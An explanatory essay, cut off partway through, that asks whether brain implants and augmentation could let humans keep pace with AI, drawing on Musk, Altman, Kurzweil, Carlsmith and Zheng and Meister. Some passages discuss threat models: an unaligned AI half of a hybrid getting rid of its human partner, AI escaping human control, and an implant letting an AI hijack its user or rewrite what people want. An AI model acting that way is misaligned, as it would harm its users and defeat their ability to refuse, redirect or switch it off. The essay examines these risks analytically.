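# Whether human augmentation and brain-computer interfaces could keep pace with machine intelligence

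## What does it mean to keep pace with AI by merging with it?

Merging with AI is a proposal to connect people's brains to intelligent machines so that people can keep up with the machines instead of competing with them. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 largely for this purpose, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since co-founded a rival, Merge Labs. People in Silicon Valley call the idea "the Merge", which *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

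People on both sides of the argument use its terms loosely. Here, augmentation means any technical way of raising a person's mental abilities above their natural level, whether by implant, drug, gene or tool. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses the narrower term "enhancement" only for changes to a person's own functioning. By that definition, a calculator is not an enhancement, because it gets the multiplication right without making its owner better at arithmetic. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. A hybrid is a person and machine components working together as one unit, whether an implant or a screen joins them. A merger is the extreme case, in which a person and an AI system think and decide as one.

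Keeping pace means that augmented people or hybrids stay about as capable as the best AI systems that have no human part. Someone with a good chatbot will usually outdo someone without one, but to keep pace they must also match that chatbot, or next year's, working alone. Most advocates of merger worry about competing with superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

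### Musk's argument for Neuralink

Musk explained his reasoning most fully in 2017, in interviews with the writer Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence and thought nobody was going to stop it, though two years earlier he had told Urban that people should not build such a thing. Beyond that point, he saw a danger that a small group might monopolise the power of AI, or that an AI system might escape everyone's control. Even without a disaster, he thought, people who stayed as they were would end up useless or as something like pets, and he called being a house cat "a good outcome".

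He went on to say that the link between people and computers is slow, especially from person to computer, because someone replying on a phone types with only two thumbs. An AI system with so slow a partner would in practice act independently, he argued, and the more separate it became, the more likely its goals would be to conflict with human ones. His remedy was to put electrodes in the brain and raise the bandwidth by orders of magnitude, so that the AI system becomes part of the person.

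The plan also had a political purpose. Musk and Altman had set up OpenAI as a nonprofit to spread AI technology widely, so that no single owner could use it to dominate. Neuralink was meant to complement this by giving billions of people their own AI extensions, and they would decide the future collectively. Urban compared this to a world in which everyone is Superman, so no one Superman can do much harm.

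Musk also wanted a merged interface to exist before superintelligence got too far ahead, and he had passed over genetics because humans take twenty years to grow up. In 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use the devices in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. Vance reports that Neuralink's first human recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, got his implant in January 2024.

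"Bandwidth" can refer to two different quantities in this argument. One is interface capacity, which is how much neural signal a device can record or stimulate, and which depends on its channels and their resolution. The other is information rate, which is the bits per second of meaningful choice that a person actually conveys or takes in. Musk's complaint about thumbs concerns the information rate, but an implant company can most directly improve interface capacity. Increasing that capacity doesn't necessarily increase the information rate, because a device can record more neural signal without the person making choices any faster.

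Urban says that a person with such a link would experience the AI system as a further layer of the self. The brain already has a limbic system, which supplies drives and emotions, and a cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People say "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the hunger to their limbic system. In the same way, Urban says, a person whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an inner conflict. Musk called this a "tertiary layer" and insisted that "it's not some thing that you offload to, it's you."

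Urban admits that he could hold on to this idea only for moments at a time. He grasped it one night, then tried to explain it to a friend the next day and confused them both. He also put it to Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, a person's thinking and a computer's would still differ vastly in speed. Musk granted that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". His reply supports the view that a wide link is better than a narrow one, but leaves open whether any link would be wide enough to keep pace with AI.

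In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav objects to the comparison with the limbic system. A superintelligent partner might be a more intelligent optimiser than its user, with different goals, but the limbic system does not stand in that relation to the cortex. A defender could answer that Musk compares the AI to the cortex, the more intelligent layer, which works largely in the service of older drives. But the cortex and limbic system evolved together in one body and die if it dies, whereas an AI system that a company trains in a data centre does not depend on its user's survival.

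How merging would work is even less clear. Erler and Müller find the details of Musk's radical augmentation much less clear than the reasoning behind it. niplav looked for a public explanation of what merging would consist of, found none, and concluded that most proposals amount to faster interaction, with operations that someone could already carry out more slowly at a keyboard.

### Altman, Kurzweil and the companies of 2026

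Altman's version is looser than Musk's and asks for less hardware. In 2017 Altman, in *The Merge*, a short blog post, wrote that the process had begun some years before, since phones already told people what to do and search engines shaped what they thought. He expected it to continue gradually, and allowed it many forms: electrodes in the brain, or simply a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", on the ground that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it is better to be one team. The alternative he offered was that people would serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

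If merging is defined so broadly that friendship with a chatbot counts, then people are plainly merging with AI, but this gives no reason to think that they will keep up with it. Altman has continued to write about merging, and in June 2025, according to TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) quotes a post of 1 May 2026 in which he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The magazine contrasted that reassurance with his 2017 post, which it took as evidence that he had not expected humanity to last long in its present form.

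Altman's own company in the field, Merge Labs, was announced publicly on 15 January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes its long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity", alongside the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. Vance's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, in Core Memory, reports that the company raised $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) says such sums reflect investors' expectation that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment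 their brains.

Merge Labs intends to avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes its staff's plan to connect with neurons through molecules and carry the signals by ultrasound. Blania, one of the founders, told Core Memory that he and his colleagues had surveyed the field and judged that no existing approach would lead to what they needed. They expected their own to probably take many years, with medical trials coming first. He wants a device that lets people use very capable AI to imagine and understand more, so that the technology means something to them. Unlike Musk, he did not present the device as a defence against AI.

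The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees merger more as a result of progress in computing than as an emergency measure. He popularised the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Fortune (2026), he expected human-level AI around 2029 and expected humans and computers to essentially merge around 2045. In September 2026 he became a product and vision advisor to Subsense, a California startup that hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic cap. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kurzweil described phones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI, the same argument Musk makes about the link. Subsense has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice.

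Musk's view of humanity's role has changed. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for the machines, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he said playing this part could count as success for humanity if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety. A bootloader has nothing to do once the main program is running, so people in this role would not be keeping pace with AI.

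He went further on a podcast of 1 December. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and thought that even trillions of people could not match the machines' computing power. He still wanted people to remain as a last safeguard, even if technology greatly raised human intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. So the founder of Neuralink does not now expect augmented humans to equal the machines, and perhaps he never did. In 2017 he had already told Urban that AI would vastly surpass human abilities, and he hoped that linking it to human wills would produce the results people wanted.

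### Four goals and three degrees of joining

These statements conflate at least four things that someone might want from a merger, and a merger could achieve some without the others. The most demanding is equal ability, which requires a hybrid to do intellectual work about as well as the best AI system on its own. Continued economic usefulness requires only that people can still do something others will pay for, which is possible even for a worker far less able than the AI system.

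Control over AI means that people decide what the systems do and can overrule them. Equal ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An owner can direct employees much cleverer than she is, and a brilliant person merged with AI may have no say over an AI system that somebody else runs. Musk's 2017 argument for merging was mostly about control. By 20 October 2026 he had come to question whether humans could keep final control of a superintelligence, as he told the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that 虎嗅网 translated as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

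Another goal is to help make AI safe through alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. niplav lists several ways a BCI might contribute. It might help researchers think better. It might let a person signal directly how desirable a proposed outcome is, so that an AI system could search for outcomes people rate highly. Or it might let a supervisor follow the system's reasoning in real time and catch it going wrong. Augmented researchers would meet this goal if they solved the problem in time, even if machines overtook them soon afterward.

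Separating control from safety reveals a problem with Musk's plan. If the AI half of a merger is not aligned, niplav argues, it has a reason to get rid of the human half, which can interfere with its goals, and if it is already aligned, the merger is not what made it safe. Here niplav openly assumes an AI system that single-mindedly maximises some objective, so the argument is weaker to the extent that real systems are not like that. Advocates still have to explain what merging itself contributes to safety.

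People could merge with AI to different degrees. The loosest is tool use, where the machine stays outside the body and the person consults it, as with a phone or a chatbot. An implant moves the connection inside the skull and may speed it up, but the brain still does its own thinking. Replacement goes further and hands some of the brain's functions, such as memory or planning, to a machine. The most extreme form of replacement is whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, with no biological parts.

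Urban's essay shows how easily a writer can move from one degree of merging to another. The device he describes is an implant, but the experience, in which the AI finds the answer and the person feels that they found it, is closer to replacement. He also distinguishes levels of access to knowledge. At one level, a person knows a fact from the cloud the instant they want it, as though they had always known it. At the highest, they understand something complex, such as *Moby Dick*, as if they had read and thought about it. The author Ramez Naam told Urban that he considered all the levels possible with enough time, but that the highest would take very long to arrive, if it ever did. That level seems to require changes throughout the brain, whereas fetching a fact needs only a good connection.

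Critics doubt that any of these methods would let people keep pace with AI, for three reasons. First, once machines do most of the thinking in a hybrid, the brain adds too little for a better link to matter. Second, AI will surpass people before interfaces good enough to make a difference are available to healthy users. Third, companies or states that run AI systems without human involvement will outcompete those that keep people involved.

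## What does a brain add once machines do most of the thinking?

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent eight years in Japan trying to build an artificial brain, made the first of these objections with a story about a baby. In *The Artilect War* (2001), de Garis imagined a mother who adds a "grain of sugar" to her newborn's brain, by which he meant a speck of matter that computes with its individual atoms. He thought such a speck could outcompute a human brain by a factor of trillions. The child would then spend about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts, and the rest on whatever occupies the speck. De Garis concluded that the mother has in effect killed her baby and put an "artilect in human disguise" in its place. (Artilect, short for artificial intellect, is his word for a machine of godlike intelligence.)

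Supporters of merging brains with computers have also accepted that the biological part will eventually contribute little. The physicist Stephen Hawking had called for direct connections between brains and computers, and Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed that they were desirable and inevitable. He recommended nanobots, robots small enough to sit among neurons and communicate with them wirelessly. But he thought that even these would let humans keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", to about the middle of the century. His reason, which he credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec, was that a hybrid brain will eventually be 99.999…% nonbiological, which makes the biological portion "pretty trivial".

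*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for coping with advanced AI, treats these as one argument that merging is pointless because the biological component becomes insignificant and the hybrid hardly differs from a machine with no human part. In the original texts, though, the two men have different worries. De Garis was answering people who hoped that cyborgs would prevent a war he expected between the builders of artilects and their opponents. He thought the child would have an artilect's full ability, which is why he expected the opponents to hate cyborgs as much as machines.

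The brain's shrinking share of the thinking doesn't by itself stop a hybrid from keeping pace, because a hybrid that contains the best machine is at least as capable as that machine unless the brain slows it down. But it is harder to say that the person is keeping pace when nearly all the ability comes from the machine. This did not trouble Kurzweil, who regards AI as derived from human intelligence and so as the next step of one civilisation. By that standard, however, humanity would also be keeping up if the AI system had no living human attached.

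Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that whether an augmented person stays human depends on how the brain is augmented. With a prosthetic extension that uses the brain's own architecture and integrates with it gradually, someone might stay roughly human and keep their values. Connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could substantially change how the original brain works. This is a good answer to de Garis's story, because if the extension thinks as the person does, there is little reason to count only the original tissue as human.

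A brain-like extension is less help with keeping pace, because it inherits the brain's design. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a living bird until it can carry passengers. But they also suggest that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Copying the brain may well be the faster way to a first working mind. After that, a designer who doesn't have to follow the brain can choose whatever runs best on the available hardware, while a person with a brain-like extension can't do so without becoming less like a person.

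### Adding the brain to the machine

The simplest way to quantify the brain's shrinking share is to add its ability to that of the machine attached to it. Suppose both start at 1, and the machine's ability doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After n years the machine's ability is 2^n, and the brain's share of the total is 1/(1 + 2^n).

| Years | Machine | Brain's share | Hybrid's lead over the machine alone |
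| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 16 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 12 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.0001% | 43 seconds |

The last column shows how long the machine would need, growing alone, to reach the hybrid's current level. The table reaches de Garis's trillionth in year 40. If doubling takes two years instead of one, everything takes twice as long, but the end result is the same.

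In this model, the hybrid never falls behind the machine, because it consists of the machine plus a brain. But the brain soon adds almost nothing, and improving it makes little difference. Doubling the brain's ability in year ten raises its share of the total from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The model is right only if some amount of machine thought can replace an hour of human thought. The person must also not delay or confuse the machine, and the hybrid's machine must be as good as its rivals'. The hybrid will do worse than the model predicts if the machine has to wait for the person, and better if the person can do something the machine can't.

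### How brains and chips compare

De Garis's own numbers were far more extreme. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper that reused an earlier title, he put the brain at 10^16 bits per second: 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections, each carrying at most about 10 bits per second. He put a hand-held artilect at about 10^40 bits per second. That figure assumed that engineers would be storing one bit on each atom by about 2020, and nobody sells such a device in 2026. But in the adding model, the brain's share is negligible even if the machine processes only a thousand times as many bits per second.

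Other writers start by comparing the speeds of neurons and computer chips. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put a neuron's peak rate at about 200 Hz, or 200 times a second. A modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar comparison but allows that it might take a thousand transistor operations to match one neural operation. Even then, a chip that switches a billion times a second would be about ten thousand times faster than a neuron that fires a hundred times a second.

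Neither ratio measures how much faster a machine thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, works through the delays in the A100, a chip widely used for AI. The chip needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation, and about 100 microseconds for one that uses the hardware efficiently. A model has to do many of these multiplications in sequence to produce each word. If it needed 400 (a number chosen only for illustration) at 100 microseconds each, a word would take 40 milliseconds. People speak at roughly 400 milliseconds a word, so the machine would be ten times faster, rather than ten million. Newer chips are faster, but the brain's share of the thinking shrinks mainly because companies can run so many machines at once.

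Total computing power is therefore the more useful comparison, though nobody knows the brain's figure with much precision. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can. Floating-point operations are arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication. His preferred method is to count the signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

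Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. When he scaled up from artificial networks that predict the retina's output, he got 10^16 to 10^20, though he was very unsure of those figures. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure what a neuron does with its inputs while an animal is behaving, so they can't tell how much detail a model may leave out. Carlsmith also warns against calling any of these numbers "equivalent" to a brain, which he compares to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. He was estimating how much computing power would be sufficient, and a well-designed machine might need much less.

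These uncertainties are huge when expressed in hardware. Carlsmith's reference chip, the V100, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten of them would match his central estimate, but it would take ten million to reach 10^21. In the adding model, though, a factor of a million is only 20 doublings. If Carlsmith's central estimate is a million times too low, and machines otherwise double yearly, the brain's share becomes negligible 20 years later than it would have. That is a long time for anyone now alive, but it is a delay all the same. (Hardware isn't ability, and Carlsmith stressed in 2020 that the right software might be very hard to create. Progress in AI since then has made that less of a comfort.)

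The brain does have one large advantage, its energy efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts, so at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s it would get 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s from each watt. A V100 draws about 300 watts and gets roughly 150 times less from each. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts, which still leaves the brain some 35 times more efficient. If the brain does the equivalent of more computation than that estimate, its lead is greater.

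Physics limits how large that lead can be. Another of Carlsmith's methods combines the brain's power use with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, so the brain can't perform more operations than that if each one erases at least one bit. This limit is only seven times the 10^21 that Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough, but about 70,000 times the top of the range from his preferred method.

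The brain's efficiency would protect its share of a hybrid's thinking only if electricity were the main limit on how much thinking gets done. The machine half can draw on the grid, and at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses seven cents' worth of electricity an hour, far less than it costs to hire a person. The brain's 20-watt power use is better evidence that chips can still improve a great deal.

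### When the machine has to wait

Much work comes in steps that depend on one another, so when a person does one of the steps, the machine has to wait. Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the time the rest takes. If a project takes 100 hours, 5 of which need a human, and machines do the other 95 hours of work s times faster, the project takes 5 + 95/s hours. That is 14.5 hours with machines ten times faster, and just under 6 with machines a hundred times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines, the 5 human hours would remain, so the project could be finished at most 20 times faster.

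Augmentation looks much better here than it did in the adding model. Before any automation, doubling the person's speed saves only 2.5 hours out of 100, too little for almost anyone to have brain surgery. With infinitely fast machines, it cuts the project from 5 hours to 2.5, which is 40 times faster than the original 100. A faster human is therefore worth more as the machines improve, and Musk's complaint about slow thumbs makes sense.

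The hybrid falls behind once a machine can also do the human's five hours of work. A machine working 1,000 times faster than a person would finish the whole project in six minutes, while the hybrid would need 5.1 hours, or 2.6 with the augmented human. Augmentation cuts the hybrid's disadvantage from about 51-fold to 26-fold, but faster machines would widen the gap again. Whether the human step remains depends on why it needs a person. If a law requires a doctor's signature, the step remains no matter what machines can do. But a person who is there only because machines are bad at that part will no longer be needed when machines get better at it.

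niplav describes the same reversal. While the AI part of a hybrid is weaker than the person, it holds the pair back, but once it passes human level in most of what the task requires, the person does. niplav adds that the AI system's abstractions may become increasingly alien, so that someone has to translate them into human concepts. That would add to the five hours just as the machine was getting through the other ninety-five faster.

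Here niplav's main doubt about interfaces also applies, which is that they offer only a constant-factor advantage. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI systems, an AI system that becomes twice as fast or intelligent cancels the gain. If AI systems double in speed or intelligence every year, a twofold gain lasts one year and a tenfold gain a little over three. For the advantage to last Kurzweil's couple of decades, the gain would have to be about a millionfold. To keep up permanently, people would need an interface that kept doubling in usefulness every year while the brain stayed the same, and the rate at which brains take in and give out information may end that doubling early.

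niplav grants that more interaction can "have a quality of its own" and that people dispute how quickly AI systems can gain in ability. A year's advantage might also be worth a great deal to someone who needed only a year, for instance to finish a piece of safety research. For anyone who wants to keep pace, it puts off the problem.

### Skills that machines lack

A person's prospects are best if they contribute something machines can't. Suppose someone's judgement about which results to pursue makes a machine's output 10% more valuable. When the output is worth $1,000 a day, the judgement adds $100. If the machine improves until its output is worth $1 million a day, the same judgement adds $100,000. The person's contribution is now worth a thousand times more, even though they have learned nothing new, and its share of the total is unchanged. Economists call two inputs complements when more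 of one makes the other more valuable.

An article in The Conversation that answered Musk's call for people to become cyborgs suggests that people could "fill in the gaps" where algorithms are weak, such as in decisions that depend on context. For example, an airport face-scanning system may mistake a person for a bicycle after someone alters less than 1% of the image, but a human officer might not be fooled. The article also predicts that this usefulness will fade, since there may be less reason to keep people involved as the technology improves.

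The benefit of adding a person can fade even if the machine never acquires the person's skill. Suppose a face scanner judges 100,000 travellers and gets 5,000 wrong. An officer reviews its verdicts, corrects half of the mistakes, and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct verdicts. That leaves 2,500 old errors and adds 950 new ones, so the total falls from 5,000 to 3,450. Now suppose a better scanner gets only 100 wrong. At the same rates, the officer corrects 50 mistakes but wrongly overrules 999 correct verdicts, so the total rises from 100 to 1,049. The officer still catches errors that the machine misses, but to reduce the total they would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 2,000 correct verdicts.

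As machines improve, a human skill therefore remains a useful complement only if the machine still lacks it and the person can apply it without doing more harm than good. Augmentation might help with the second condition if it made people better at knowing when not to intervene.

### Can the person just supply the goals?

Making a machine more capable does not make it want what a particular person wants, so a person's will seems to be something a brain could always add. Elon Musk has relied on this idea. In August 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that an AI system exchanging terabits per second with someone who manages only bits would find it "like talking to a tree". When Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk suggested that they could be a "source of will". He said that just as the cortex mostly serves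 the limbic system, AI might "in a benign scenario" be trying to keep the limbic system happy. In an earlier interview, excerpted on organism.earth, he said that if billions of people merged with AI in this way, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will".

If the brain contributes only goals, the case for a fast implant is weaker, because people can express many goals in a sentence and a keyboard is quick enough for that. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research suggesting that people often don't know their own values and can't put them all into words. An advocate could therefore argue that a neural link might help by conveying what a sentence leaves out. But niplav thinks the brain is unlikely to keep its final goals separate from its plans and habits in a form that an AI system could use.

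Setting the goals does not make the person a source of the hybrid's capability. If two copies of one AI system worked on the same theorem, and one got the task from a person with an implant while the other read it from a text file, they would find the proof at the same time. The person's choice of theorem may matter enormously, but it doesn't improve the system's ability to prove it. The hybrid is as capable as the best AI system because it contains that system, and it would be just as capable without the person's participation.

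Setting goals also takes thought. Fridman objected that human will isn't only a matter of the limbic system, and Musk agreed that people have "higher level goals", such as his own goal of understanding the universe. Someone who wants a fair pension system has to compare possible versions of it. If an AI system drafts the versions and predicts their effects, the person chooses among summaries the system wrote. They can check its work in detail and become the slow step again, or trust it and have less control over the outcome than they think.

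Making the limbic system happy is also a dangerous goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a machine built to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to provide. A chatbot can only try to persuade people to want something else, but an implant that stimulates neurons gives an AI system a more direct route. niplav points out that write access to the nervous system would make it easier to hijack the user. A device that only reads from the brain avoids this danger but gives up half of the two-way link that merger is supposed to provide.

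The reply depends on Musk's condition, "in a benign scenario". The AI system must already care what its user wants, and in that case, as niplav objected, the link is not what makes it safe. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted by a commenter beneath niplav's essay, adds that such a system could provide the link later if people still wanted one.

A person who contributes only goals is being served by AI, not keeping pace with it. That may be a good life, and better than the one Musk imagined for unaugmented people, whom he compared to house cats. But a well-kept cat also has its wants met by someone much cleverer, so the person is better off only if they can refuse what the system offers, give it different instructions or turn it off. A faster connection doesn't guarantee that they can do any of these.

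## How fast can information get in and out of a person?

Musk's complaint about slow thumbs assumes that the brain has much more to send than thumbs can type. To test that, researchers measure how much information a person conveys, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so choosing one conveys three bits. In general, choosing one of n equally likely options conveys log₂ n bits.

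A choice carries fewer bits on average when some options are more likely than others, because a listener could have guessed part of the message. This average is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. A person's information rate is the entropy multiplied by the number of choices they make each second.

English is very predictable. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits, but anyone who has read "United States of Ameri" learns almost nothing from the next two letters. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess passages one letter at a time, and in 1951 he estimated that a character of English carries only about one bit. At six characters a word, counting the space, that gives:

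- Speech at 150 words a minute: 150 × 6 × 1 ÷ 60 = 15 bits per second
- Typing at 40 words a minute: 40 × 6 × 1 ÷ 60 = 4 bits per second

So Musk has a point about keyboards, since an ordinary typist could convey information almost four times as fast by talking. But people can already talk to computers without an implant, and if they speak about as fast as they can decide what to say, an implant can't add much speed.

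### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gathers measurements of this kind from laboratory experiments going back to the 1950s and from memory contests, speedcubing and video games. For each task, the two Caltech neuroscientists worked out how many outcomes a person could produce and how long the person took. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so a typist who strikes a key a millisecond late conveys no extra information. They concluded that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing.

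| Task | What counts as information | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 1,467 digits recalled correctly | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Which lamp lit up | about 5 |
| Tetris at the top level | Where each piece goes and which way it faces | about 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | Distance and size of the target | 10–12 |
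| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | The arrangement of the cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck | The order of 52 cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Characters read | 28–45 |
| Recognising line drawings | Objects named, out of about 1,000 | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | The sounds of recorded speech | 39 |

The lamp figure comes from a line of experiments that W. E. Hick began in 1952. He asked people to press the matching key when one of two to ten lamps lit up, and found that their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Each doubling therefore added the same delay, about a fifth of a second at 5 bits per second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* concludes from this that people gain information at a constant rate however hard the choice is. In 1954, Paul Fitts measured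 the information rate of movement by scoring the difficulty of each target in bits and dividing by the time people took to reach it. Pointing devices can be measured in the same unit. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a mouse carried about 5 to 6 bits per second and the BCI less than half a bit.

Slow muscles don't seem to explain such low numbers. Zheng and Meister tested this explanation with blindfolded speedcubing, in which the competitor studies the cube, then solves it blindfolded. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, including about 5.5 seconds of looking. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. He then solved it in just over seven seconds, or about 9 bits per second. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he would have spent far less time looking than solving.

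Having to hold the cube in memory may have slowed him, but a much longer wait did not mean slower intake for a champion at memorising cards. The champion looked at a shuffled deck for 12.74 seconds, began recalling it five minutes after first seeing it, and got the order right. That is about 226 bits, taken in at 17.7 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

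The senses take in information much faster than a person can act on it. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this before it leaves the eye, and the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister round the intake to a billion bits per second, which is 100 million times the 10 bits per second that a person acts on. Neuroscientists have no good explanation for this ratio. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, also transmits about 10 bits per second.

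Zheng and Meister apply their result to Neuralink. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for people's feeling that their inner life is much richer than anything they could express in real time. They compare this to vision. Only the centre of gaze is sharp, but people feel that they see the whole scene sharply because they can look at any part of it whenever they like. Similarly, Zheng and Meister argue, someone who could do any of about a thousand things in the next second feels able to do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he "could just use a telephone".

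### How far to trust the figure

Ten bits per second is a loose summary of estimates that range from 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates are good to within a factor of two, but the choice of what to count can change an estimate by more than that. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives two published estimates, 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the words. The higher estimate includes much that a listener could have predicted. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which analyses how people work with AI agents, puts the ceiling for speech at about 20 bits per second.

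At least one entry, the 7 bits per second for Tetris, looks too low. Zheng and Meister allow 36 placements for each piece, which is about 5.2 bits, and three or four pieces a second, which comes to between 16 and 21 bits per second. But none of these corrections lends much support to Musk's premise. Even if the true figure is 50, people still convey a tiny fraction of what their senses deliver, and speech already achieves most of that rate.

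A more serious criticism is that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals by which people stand, walk and recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski titled their 2025 reply in Nature Neuroscience *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Merger with AI depends on conscious signals, because people can't tell an AI system what they want using the signals that keep them upright. An implant might still use those unconscious signals to control a robotic body.

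Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, has an interest in finding the figure too low, but he mostly accepts it. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates how much information it would take to describe a person's posture. With 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second, it would take about 465 bits per second, though the true rate is lower because joints don't move independently. He infers that the body could express far more than the mind gives it, which is the reverse of what Musk supposed. Angle defends high-capacity implants for other reasons, chiefly that people want to see and move again, and that a spoken description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it.

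Bits are also a poor measure of thinking. *Information Theory and Cognition* cautions that information theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, whereas people who study cognition care about a particular one. A chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, whether she thought for a second or for half an hour. Her brain may do an enormous amount of work in that half hour, but the information rate doesn't measure it. A low rate therefore doesn't show that brains do little. This doesn't help the case for implants, though, because a device that transmitted her decision instantly would save her only the second it takes to move the piece.

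### What more electrodes would improve

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why adding electrodes to an implant probably won't raise information rates in proportion. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, divides what people call bandwidth into three parts: interface capacity, the neural information that software can decode from the recording, and what the person selects and confirms as their own expression.

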